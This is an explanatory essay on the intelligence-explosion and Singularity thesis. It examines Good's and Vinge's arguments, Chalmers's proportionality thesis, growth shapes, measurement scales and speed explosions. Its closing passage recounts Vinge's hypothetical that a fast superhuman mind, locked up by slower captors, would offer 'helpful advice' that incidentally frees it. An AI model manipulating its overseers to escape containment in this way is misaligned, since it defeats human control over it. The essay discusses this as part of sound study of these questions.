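# Whether an intelligence explosion requires accelerating gains in the quality and speed of intelligence, and what would have to be true for a Singularity

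## What is meant by an intelligence explosion and a Singularity

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which intelligent systems build more intelligent successors, which do the same, until the systems soon far exceed human ability. A technological Singularity is the transformation of technology and society that would follow. For decades people discussed both ideas mostly outside universities, in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Today the heads of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies use the terms in public. People still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would require better minds or only faster ones, whether the gains would have to accelerate, and whether the process would need machines or could happen through people with augmented brains.

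### Good's argument

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a first version by the statistician I. J. Good in 1959. The version usually quoted is Good's 1965 paper. Its central passage, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reproduces in *The Singularity*, begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

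Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human engineer. It could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. In the abstract, he wrote that he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

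The argument treats machine design as one skill among others, so a machine better than people at everything would also be better at design. The passage does not say how much better each machine would be than the one before, or how long each would take to build. A machine that is better than people at design may also still be unable to design something better than itself, a gap that Chalmers tries to close with an explicit set of premises.

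### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its other name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, not all of which require the new minds to be machines. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. He called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely easier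 than pure AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes the same loop with people in it, where humans with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their added intelligence to design the next generation of those interfaces.

Whatever the route, Vinge expected greater minds to make progress much faster, including progress in creating still greater minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds greater than ours would create a similar gap between themselves and us, and at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

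Good described a mechanism, while Vinge was mainly interested in a limit to what people can foresee. Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical advances that nobody properly absorbed.

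### Three senses of one word

The word has since spread well beyond Vinge's meaning. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with popularising it in a 2005 book, in which he expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the Singularity both as already here and as still to come. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was "past the event horizon", and in July 2026 he said that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he was saying it was still "on the eve", according to Sanders' *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), which adds that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the word "foothills" in May, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*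 (2026). These remarks are hard to reconcile unless the word means something different in each.

Chalmers distinguishes loose, moderate and strict senses of "Singularity". The answer to whether a Singularity requires accelerating gains in the quality and speed of intelligence is different for each sense.

In the loose sense, a singularity is accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. This doesn't require any mind to improve. Change can speed up because there are more engineers with more money and better tools, even if each engineer is no smarter or faster than before. Von Neumann's remark and much of Kurzweil's writing fit this sense.

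Chalmers himself uses "Singularity" in a moderate sense, to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's recursion, whether or not anything speeds up or goes to infinity. Minds must get better, and Chalmers assumes that speed alone does not make them more intelligent, so a population of faster but no cleverer minds would not qualify, however much it achieved. Greater speed is not required, since he treats an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion as logically independent. The definition does not require accelerating gains in intelligence either, because many equal gains can lead to the same level of intelligence as a few growing ones.

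The steps have to come at a reasonable pace. In a reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers defines the explosion as a rapid rise to superintelligence "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". (The phrase "intelligent systems" can include Vinge's enhanced people.) He allows decades for each main stage, but superintelligence has to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. No definition can settle whether equal steps could get there in decades, because that depends on how large the steps are and how long each one takes.

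In the strict sense of a Singularity, both speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers gives an example that builds on an older argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff about computers that speed up their own designers. Suppose that two years of thinking, as the machine experiences them, are always enough to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two years by the clock, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many rounds fit inside four years, and by then speed and intelligence have both passed every finite level. A Singularity in this sense requires the quality and speed of intelligence to rise without limit, and the rounds to keep getting shorter.

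Almost nobody expects this literally, and Chalmers points out that known physics rules it out. It is doubtful that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops. Researchers who use these models generally expect them to stop fitting reality before then. But the limit could still be very far above human intelligence. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thought is even close to what physics permits.

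The serious argument is therefore mostly about the moderate sense. Here, "intelligence explosion" means Good's process, "Singularity" means the transformation that might follow it, and "finite-time singularity" means the mathematical case in which a quantity passes every finite level before a definite date. An intelligence explosion might produce superhuman designers without much of a transformation if factories, laboratories and lawmaking still worked at their old pace.

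### Better minds, faster minds and more minds

"More intelligence" can mean several things. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished quality, speed and collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, compares these to baking better cakes, baking a cake faster and baking more cakes.

A better mind solves problems that another mind would not solve in any reasonable time. For example, a doctor might recognise a rare disease that a colleague would still miss after a week with the same notes. A faster mind does the same work in less time, like a translator who finishes a book in one day when others take ten days. Adding more minds increases the total work done, as when ten clerks process ten times as many forms as one.

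These gains are easy to confuse because they have the same effect on some jobs. When processing forms, one clerk working at ten times the speed is as good as ten clerks. On other jobs the effects differ. The reading group's guide gives the example of searching for a single fact on the internet, where a person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people find it only a little sooner than one would. Vinge distinguished speed from quality more sharply. He called a human-level mind that is only faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

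Good's definition concerns quality, since his machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. He also considered speed. In remarks collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he estimated that a computer's pulse rate would probably be about a million times the brain's, but he still gave humans the advantage in imagination. Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, because enough fast minds, or enough minds working together, would work out how to build better ones. If he is right, it matters less which gain comes first, but otherwise an explosion of speed or numbers could end with the hardest problems still unsolved.

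The number and speed of minds are also easier to measure than their quality, which has no natural unit. Nobody can say with confidence what it would mean for one mind to be twice as good as another. For example, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

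### Shapes of growth

The word "explosion" suggests a pattern of growth, and the patterns relevant here differ more than their names suggest. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. A finite-time singularity is an extreme form of super-exponential growth in which the quantity grows beyond any finite limit before a fixed date. The examples in the table all start from 1.

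| Shape | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | doubles each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential, without a singularity | multiplies by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Finite-time singularity | 5 divided by the years left until year 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | no finite value |

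The bottom row is the smallest of all for the first three years, and in year 4 it only equals the linear one. Nearly all of its growth comes just before the singularity date. Its value is about 1,800 a day before, about 44,000 an hour before, and about 158 million a second before. The row above it also grows enormously, but it has a finite value in every year, however far one extends the table. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that researchers have neglected this intermediate kind of growth, and that a real feedback loop is more likely to produce it than a finite-time singularity, mainly because each round of improvement takes some time.

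A process can also be fast without accelerating. If AI made research run at a steady ten times its former pace, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, but the curve of progress over time would keep its shape.

### What the thesis depends on

Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, is AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, whether people still do most of that work or none of it. Some writers use the term only for the end point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and describes that stage as not yet reached.

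Compute is the hardware and running time available for training AI, running it or testing ideas. With more compute, a developer can run more copies of a system and more experiments, so a shortage can slow the loop even when good ideas are plentiful.

The broad kind of recursive self-improvement is already under way, and forecasts for the narrow kind are short. Jack Clark, who heads the institute at Anthropic that studies these questions, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be a system that can make a better version of itself when told to, entirely on its own. Such a system would close Good's loop. Whether an explosion and then a Singularity would follow depends on further questions:

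1. Can a better mind always build one better still, or do the steps shrink and stop?
2. How much can faster thinking and more copies achieve if the minds are no better?
3. Do the gains have to accelerate, and can the time for each round keep falling?
4. Do improvements become harder to find faster than the researchers, human or artificial, become better at finding them?
5. Can a large gain of one kind, such as speed, make up for the lack of another, such as quality or compute?
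6. Could augmented human minds drive the process, or are they too slow to improve?
7. Would far more intelligent machines transform technology and the economy, or would experiments, construction and institutions hold them to a slower pace?
8. What could anyone measure that would show one of these conditions failing?

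## Whether better minds can keep building better minds

Good's argument leaves a gap, because a machine that outdoes human designers may not be able to design something better than itself. Chalmers tries to close this gap with premises that concern only the quality of intelligence. How fast each new mind thinks and how long it takes to build make no difference to whether the improvements can continue.

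### Three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

1. People will create AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

It follows that there will be AI++ unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters. Examples include a war, an energy shortage and a decision to stop, and he thinks the most likely are unwillingness and deliberate prevention. The argument is therefore about what minds can do, and it could be sound even if an explosion never happened.

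Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction yields human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers build today's leading systems with machine learning, which makes the second premise easier to accept than if the first AI were going to be a copied brain.

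The third premise contains the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than any person, let AI₀ be its creator, human or artificial, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s, so that δ is 1.1 if AI₁ is 10% more intelligent. The argument assumes that a system δ times as intelligent as its creator can create a system at least δ times as intelligent as itself. AI₁ can then create AI₂, AI₂ can create AI₃, and the nth system is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as AI₀. If superintelligence is a fixed multiple of human intelligence (Chalmers suggests 100, for example), a finite number of steps will reach it.

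The rule rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI₁ is the best machine that AI₀ could design. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, and therefore a 10% better designer, its best design will be 10% better than AI₀'s best design. AI₀'s best design was AI₁, so AI₁ can design a machine 10% better than itself. The thesis thus supplies the step missing from Good's argument. If 10% more intelligence meant only 5% more design ability, AI₂ would be only 5% better than AI₁, and the next gain would be smaller still.

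### How quickly the gains can shrink

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that gains that keep shrinking can converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step must be at least as large as the first. His logic is right, but anyone who expects shrinking gains will deny that the steps stay that large. A more useful question is how much the gains could shrink and still produce an explosion. In each row of the table, ability starts at 1 and the first gain is 10%.

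| Gain in each generation | After 1 | After 5 | After 10 | After 49 | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 107 | 49 |
| Always 0.1, a tenth of the starting level | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 5.90 | 990 |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 and so on | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.55 | about 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

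With a constant gain of 10% per generation, ability passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation. If the gain starts at 10% but halves each generation, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, ability levels off about 21% above the start.

The second row shows that ability can still reach 100 when percentage gains shrink from 10% to about 0.1%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general condition for unlimited growth, which is that the gains must add up to more than any finite total. Gains that shrink forever can meet this condition, as those in the third row do. But no real process could go through as many generations as that row requires, so meeting the condition is not enough for an explosion.

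When each percentage gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, ability always has a limit, and that limit is very sensitive to the fraction. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 90% as large as the last, ability levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level. At 97% the limit is about 26 times, and at 98% it is about 131 times. So if the first gain is small, returns have to stay almost constant for ability to grow a lot. Returns can diminish faster when the first gain is larger. For example, if the first generation doubles ability and each later percentage gain is 80% as large as the last, the limit is about 57 times the starting level.

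An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require gains in quality to grow, but they must not shrink too fast. Chalmers's argument requires proportionality only for the generations it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for one class of systems that can keep producing its own successors.

### The argument without "intelligence"

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that one number could describe it in both people and machines. Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion works without assuming either.

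Let G measure any ability that differs measurably between systems, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system could give to something it creates. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if multiplying G by some factor in that system and its successors multiplies G′ by at least the same factor. If programming ability meets these conditions, the same induction applies as before. If people can build a system with δ times their own programming ability, that system can build one with at least δ times its own, and so on.

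Let H be an ability that people care about, such as skill at solving scientific problems. For gains in G to carry over to H, it is enough that any given level of H always comes with a sufficiently high level of G. H doesn't have to amplify itself or rise in proportion to G. For example, if a 100-fold rise in H takes a 1,000-fold rise in G, and G grows by 10% per generation, H will rise 100-fold in 73 generations.

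This version of the argument could fail in two ways. Perhaps no ability is self-amplifying, or perhaps one is but little else improves along with it, so that machines become astonishing programmers but remain mediocre scientists. Many mental abilities tend to go together in people, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence, but that correlation might not hold in machines. Chalmers's partial answer is that G need not go along with H in the same system, as long as it goes along with the ability to create systems that have H. A brilliant programmer with no gift for diplomacy might still write a program that is good at it. Chalmers considers the strength of these correlations an open question, but he expects enough of them to make any explosion interesting.

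### Turing and the superteacher

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He argues that 10% more ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10% in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, whose advantage in design ability over an average person Chalmers considers relatively small. Turing nonetheless designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. If cases like this were typical, gains would grow from one generation to the next.

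Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example covers only one period, whereas the thesis has to hold through a long series of improvements. That period was also favourable, because Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in the 1930s and 1940s and still expect them to fall.

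Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. The G and H version allows "design ability" to replace "intelligence", but this doesn't fix the example. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements suggest that his own design ability was far above average, not just slightly above it.

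These objections seem to me right about Turing, but they remove a piece of support without showing that the thesis is false.

 Thorstad has separate reasons for expecting gains to shrink, chiefly that good ideas get harder to find as research goes on.

In his reply to critics, Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument suggested by a teacher at one of his talks. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which hardly anyone expects. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the human brain may also limit what teaching can achieve.

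The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make an intelligence explosion likely. A defender has to show that designing minds differs from teaching them. One plausible difference is that a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, while a designer of machines can change the architecture, the learning method and the hardware. That removes one limit, but it doesn't establish the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thought his argument's success might depend largely on that thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper concentrated on it.

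### Evidence from hominid brains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that if each improvement to a mind were much harder than the last, natural selection should have taken longer and longer to produce each advance. He sees no sign of this in human evolution. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern people.

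His other evidence is that hominid brains grew even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with fewer neurons. If extra thinking brought little advantage, or extra neurons added little thinking, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in its immune system. Because brains grew instead, Yudkowsky infers that better organisation made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. He also infers that large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough here.

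Yudkowsky raises most of the objections himself. The choice of fossils is arbitrary, and minds might have improved far more in the earlier interval than in the later one. He replies that brain size rose at a steady or somewhat increasing rate, though he admits that mental improvement is hard to quantify.

Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, so that equal periods involved increasing amounts of selection. Yudkowsky thinks this likely, but argues that it leaves limited room for diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a whole population, and when it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. An advantage of 3% would take about 875 generations to spread through 500,000 individuals. If the benefit of each new mutation had become very small, most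 of the mutations would have disappeared. He allows an exception if everybody competed for the cleverest mates, since a tiny mental advantage could then bring a large reproductive one.

Language and culture pose a harder problem, because much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved, such as reaching the Moon, comes from billions of people sharing what they learn. If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, we can learn little from its benefits about what the next improvement would bring. Yudkowsky answers that people still share knowledge very imperfectly, and that printing brought large gains long after writing had. Neither point settles how much of the human advantage comes from the individual brain.

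Finally, intelligence might be far harder to evolve than our own history suggests, because of a selection effect: only planets where it evolved have anyone to study its evolution. Yudkowsky draws on work by Carl Shulman, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson about evolutionary steps so improbable that most planets never complete them. On the few planets that do, such steps should be spread fairly evenly through the planet's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are so short that they probably didn't include such a step, though one might have occurred earlier.

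The hominid record is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers millions of years of improvement. But natural selection, rather than the hominids themselves, designed their successors, and it did not become a better designer as brains improved. The record is therefore evidence about whether minds become harder to improve, but provides little evidence about whether a cleverer mind is a proportionately better designer. It also ends at the human level, where an intelligence explosion would have to begin. There may even be a hint of levelling off near the end, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky accepts that the returns to bigger brains or to further thinking may have fallen in recent evolutionary history.

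### Whether quality has a ceiling

If there were a highest possible intelligence, the series would have to stop there. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher and one of Chalmers's commentators, used simple games to consider this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and the most intelligent being imaginable could do no better than draw against that child. Chess is finite, so it also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impossibly long search. Players can therefore keep improving for a very long time, although there is a limit in principle.

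A ceiling on general intelligence requires a general measure. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), after observing how badly familiar tests transfer to machines. Feats of memory and arithmetic once seemed to be marks of human intelligence, and any computer can now perform them. Their measure scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

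Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a whole world. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit of length halves that environment's weight in the score. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 either.

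AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No physical computer could run it, because the calculation would never finish. On this measure, intelligence has a maximum that real machines might approach but could never reach.

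The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. AIXI therefore scores highest only relative to the machine that defines the weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can change the results drastically. With an unlucky choice, AIXI behaves very badly, and they conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

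Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends less on whether intelligence has a ceiling than on how far above us that ceiling is. Chalmers thinks it is far above us because evolution produced human intelligence only recently, and it would be a coincidence if it had stopped near the highest level possible. Human minds might still be at a local peak, where every small change makes them worse. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes a dead end in all of them less likely, and that designers can jump to a very different design instead of improving an old one step by step.

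There may also be a limit to what extra intelligence is good for. The novelist Greg Egan imagined a future in which any mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable, so nobody ever becomes superintelligent. The idea resembles the theorem that a universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky points out that simulating a mind that understands something is different from understanding it yourself. A person who cannot learn linear algebra could, with unlimited patience and paper, simulate a great mathematician's brain step by step and still not understand linear algebra.

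An explosion could also stop well below any ultimate limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same hardware. Training data may lack information that a system would need for certain skills. A series of improvements might also stall because of a flaw in the system that began it. Two explosions might therefore end at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would not know everything, because it would still need experiments and could not predict every chaotic process.

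### What depends on the scale

The percentages so far assume that it makes sense to call one mind 10% more intelligent than another. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds by intelligence, they would still have to decide which numbers to attach to the ranks, and claims about the speed of growth depend on that decision.

Progress at chess can be linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of winning. In the Elo model, the odds that one player will beat another are the ratio of their strengths. A rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore improves its odds against an opponent of constant strength by about 78% a year.

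Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it, and challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows exponential gains. The odds of winning are such a measure for chess and Go. But measuring by odds instead of ratings doesn't make the programs any stronger, and defenders of an intelligence explosion would have to explain why chess odds are a better guide than chess ratings to the ability to design minds.

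Thorstad also makes a fair objection to treating intelligence as proportional to hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what it means and why a further thousandfold increase on the same scale would give a machine extraordinary powers.

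Chalmers acknowledges that the proportionality thesis has the same weakness. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. For example, repeated gains of 10% become equal additions on a logarithmic scale, and each addition is a smaller percentage of the current level than the last. Chalmers therefore allows only scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, so that 100 times the human level really would be superintelligence. This keeps the conclusion meaningful, but it relies a good deal on intuition.

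A choice of scale can even create an infinity. Hutter observed that if intelligence *I* can never exceed 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) has no upper limit. It equals 10 when *I* is 0.9, and 1,000 when *I* is 0.999. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a practical counterpart, in which engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose that a system answers 90% of questions correctly and improves by two percentage points a year:

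| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Average number of questions per mistake | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 | 50 | no finite value |

Both rows describe the same system giving the same answers, but the top row is a straight line that ends at a perfect score, while the bottom row is a finite-time singularity. In year 5 the system merely stops making mistakes on questions of that kind. It may be no better at anything else, and another system might answer much harder questions. Physicists had the same problem with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. They took decades to establish that this infinity came only from their choice of coordinates.

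Some conclusions are the same on any scale that preserves the ranking of systems, such as which of two systems is better and when a system first passes a fixed test, like proving a particular theorem. Other conclusions hold only among scales that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls similar, meaning that a process that grows without limit on one also does so on the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. Exponential growth in the quantity is linear growth in its logarithm, but if either passes every finite level before some definite date, so does the other. A score with a maximum of 1 and Hutter's 1/(1 − *I*) are not similar, so infinity on Hutter's scale may be only a perfect score on the other.

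Switching to a logarithmic scale does not change the outcome of either series that began this discussion. The series with constant gains still passes any given level in the same generation, and the halving series still levels off at the same machine. But the gains are "constant" or "halving" only on the original scale, and the claim that a 10% better mind is a 10% better designer also depends on that scale. A scale-independent test of proportionality would have to specify the problems in advance, then check whether each new system could build a successor that solved some it could not solve itself.

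## What faster thinking and more copies can do

Chalmers's argument about better minds does not depend on any assumption about time. Conversely, some writers have argued that minds could bring about a Singularity just by thinking faster or becoming more numerous, without getting any better at solving problems.

### The speed explosion

The argument starts from the observation that computers double in speed at regular intervals, say every two years. If human engineers need two years of work for each doubling, machines that think as well as those engineers should also need two years of work. But machines that run twice as fast do two years of thinking in one year by the clock. In a 1996 version that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky therefore had speed double after two years, again after one more year, and then after six months, three months and six weeks. The intervals add up to four years:

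2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. After ten doublings, the machines run about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and 1.4 days remain. After 20, they run about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain.

The sum is right, but its premises are doubtful. One is that thinking is the only limit on hardware progress, although chip designers also need test chips and measurements. Another is that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, which means chips never become harder to improve. The argument also omits manufacturing time. In the eleventh round, the machines would have about 17 hours to design new chips, build the factories to make them and move onto the new hardware.

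Yudkowsky made this argument at seventeen but has since given it up. By 2013 he expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms, and thought an AI would spread onto existing hardware rather than wait for new factories. He added that the number of sequential steps a processor can do per second had barely risen since 2004.

Chalmers credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) is mainly about the number of researchers. In his model, *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers.

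d*c*/d*t* = *R* · *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* · *c*

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy new members. In the second, a larger community lowers the cost of computing faster. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the human community alone would halve that cost every four years. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

Together, the two equations make *c* infinite by a definite date, even on a small budget. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, the date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget it is about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He thought the doubtful assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling, which had so far depended on radically new technologies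 such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still considered it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years.

### What speed adds to better minds

Chalmers notes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but his combined case shows how much speed could contribute. In it, every two years of thinking produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Reaching 100 times the starting intelligence takes 49 generations, which would last 98 years with no gain in speed but last just under four years when speed doubles each generation. Almost all of the improvement comes in the last six months, because after three and a half years the machines are only 33% more intelligent than at the start.

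Speed doesn't have to go to infinity for this to work. Suppose it stops rising after 20 generations, when speed is about a million times its starting level and intelligence is 6.7 times its own. Each later generation then takes one minute, so the remaining 29 take about half an hour. Nobody could build and train a new system in a minute, so these figures aren't a forecast. But they show that speed affects how soon a series of improvements arrives, not how far it raises intelligence. If the gains in quality halved with every generation, intelligence would still level off 21% above its starting level, and greater speed would only make that happen sooner.

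### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

A speed explosion might be hard to notice from inside. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software and considers what happens as its computers become more powerful.

If the extra computing power speeds up the virtual world's inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to slow down. People outside would see the virtual world speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind as they watched, but eventually their recording equipment would be too slow as well.

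Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect as slowing the inhabitant down. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who start answering immediately. You would have more information for each decision and probably decide better, until the answers came faster than you could take them in.

If only the inhabitant speeds up, new information arrives more slowly relative to its thinking, but it has more time to reflect on that information. Hutter expects better decisions in this case as well, though there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a few observations. A very fast AI researcher would be in this position if its laboratory still ran at the old pace.

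Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, but he finds it hard to separate speed from intelligence clearly. Many programs give better answers the longer they run, so faster hardware improves the answers they can give by a deadline. A chess program on a faster computer will win more tournament games. If quality means the difficulty of the problems a mind can solve given unlimited time, the program has not improved, because the slower computer would eventually find the same moves.

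### Fast dogs and fast experts

Vinge introduced his distinction between weak and strong superhumanity while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He thought even weak superhumanity, which is human-level thought at high speed, would be enough to escape. In his example, captors who think a million times more slowly than you have shut you in your house, so one of your years lasts about half a minute for them. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your own time you would think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

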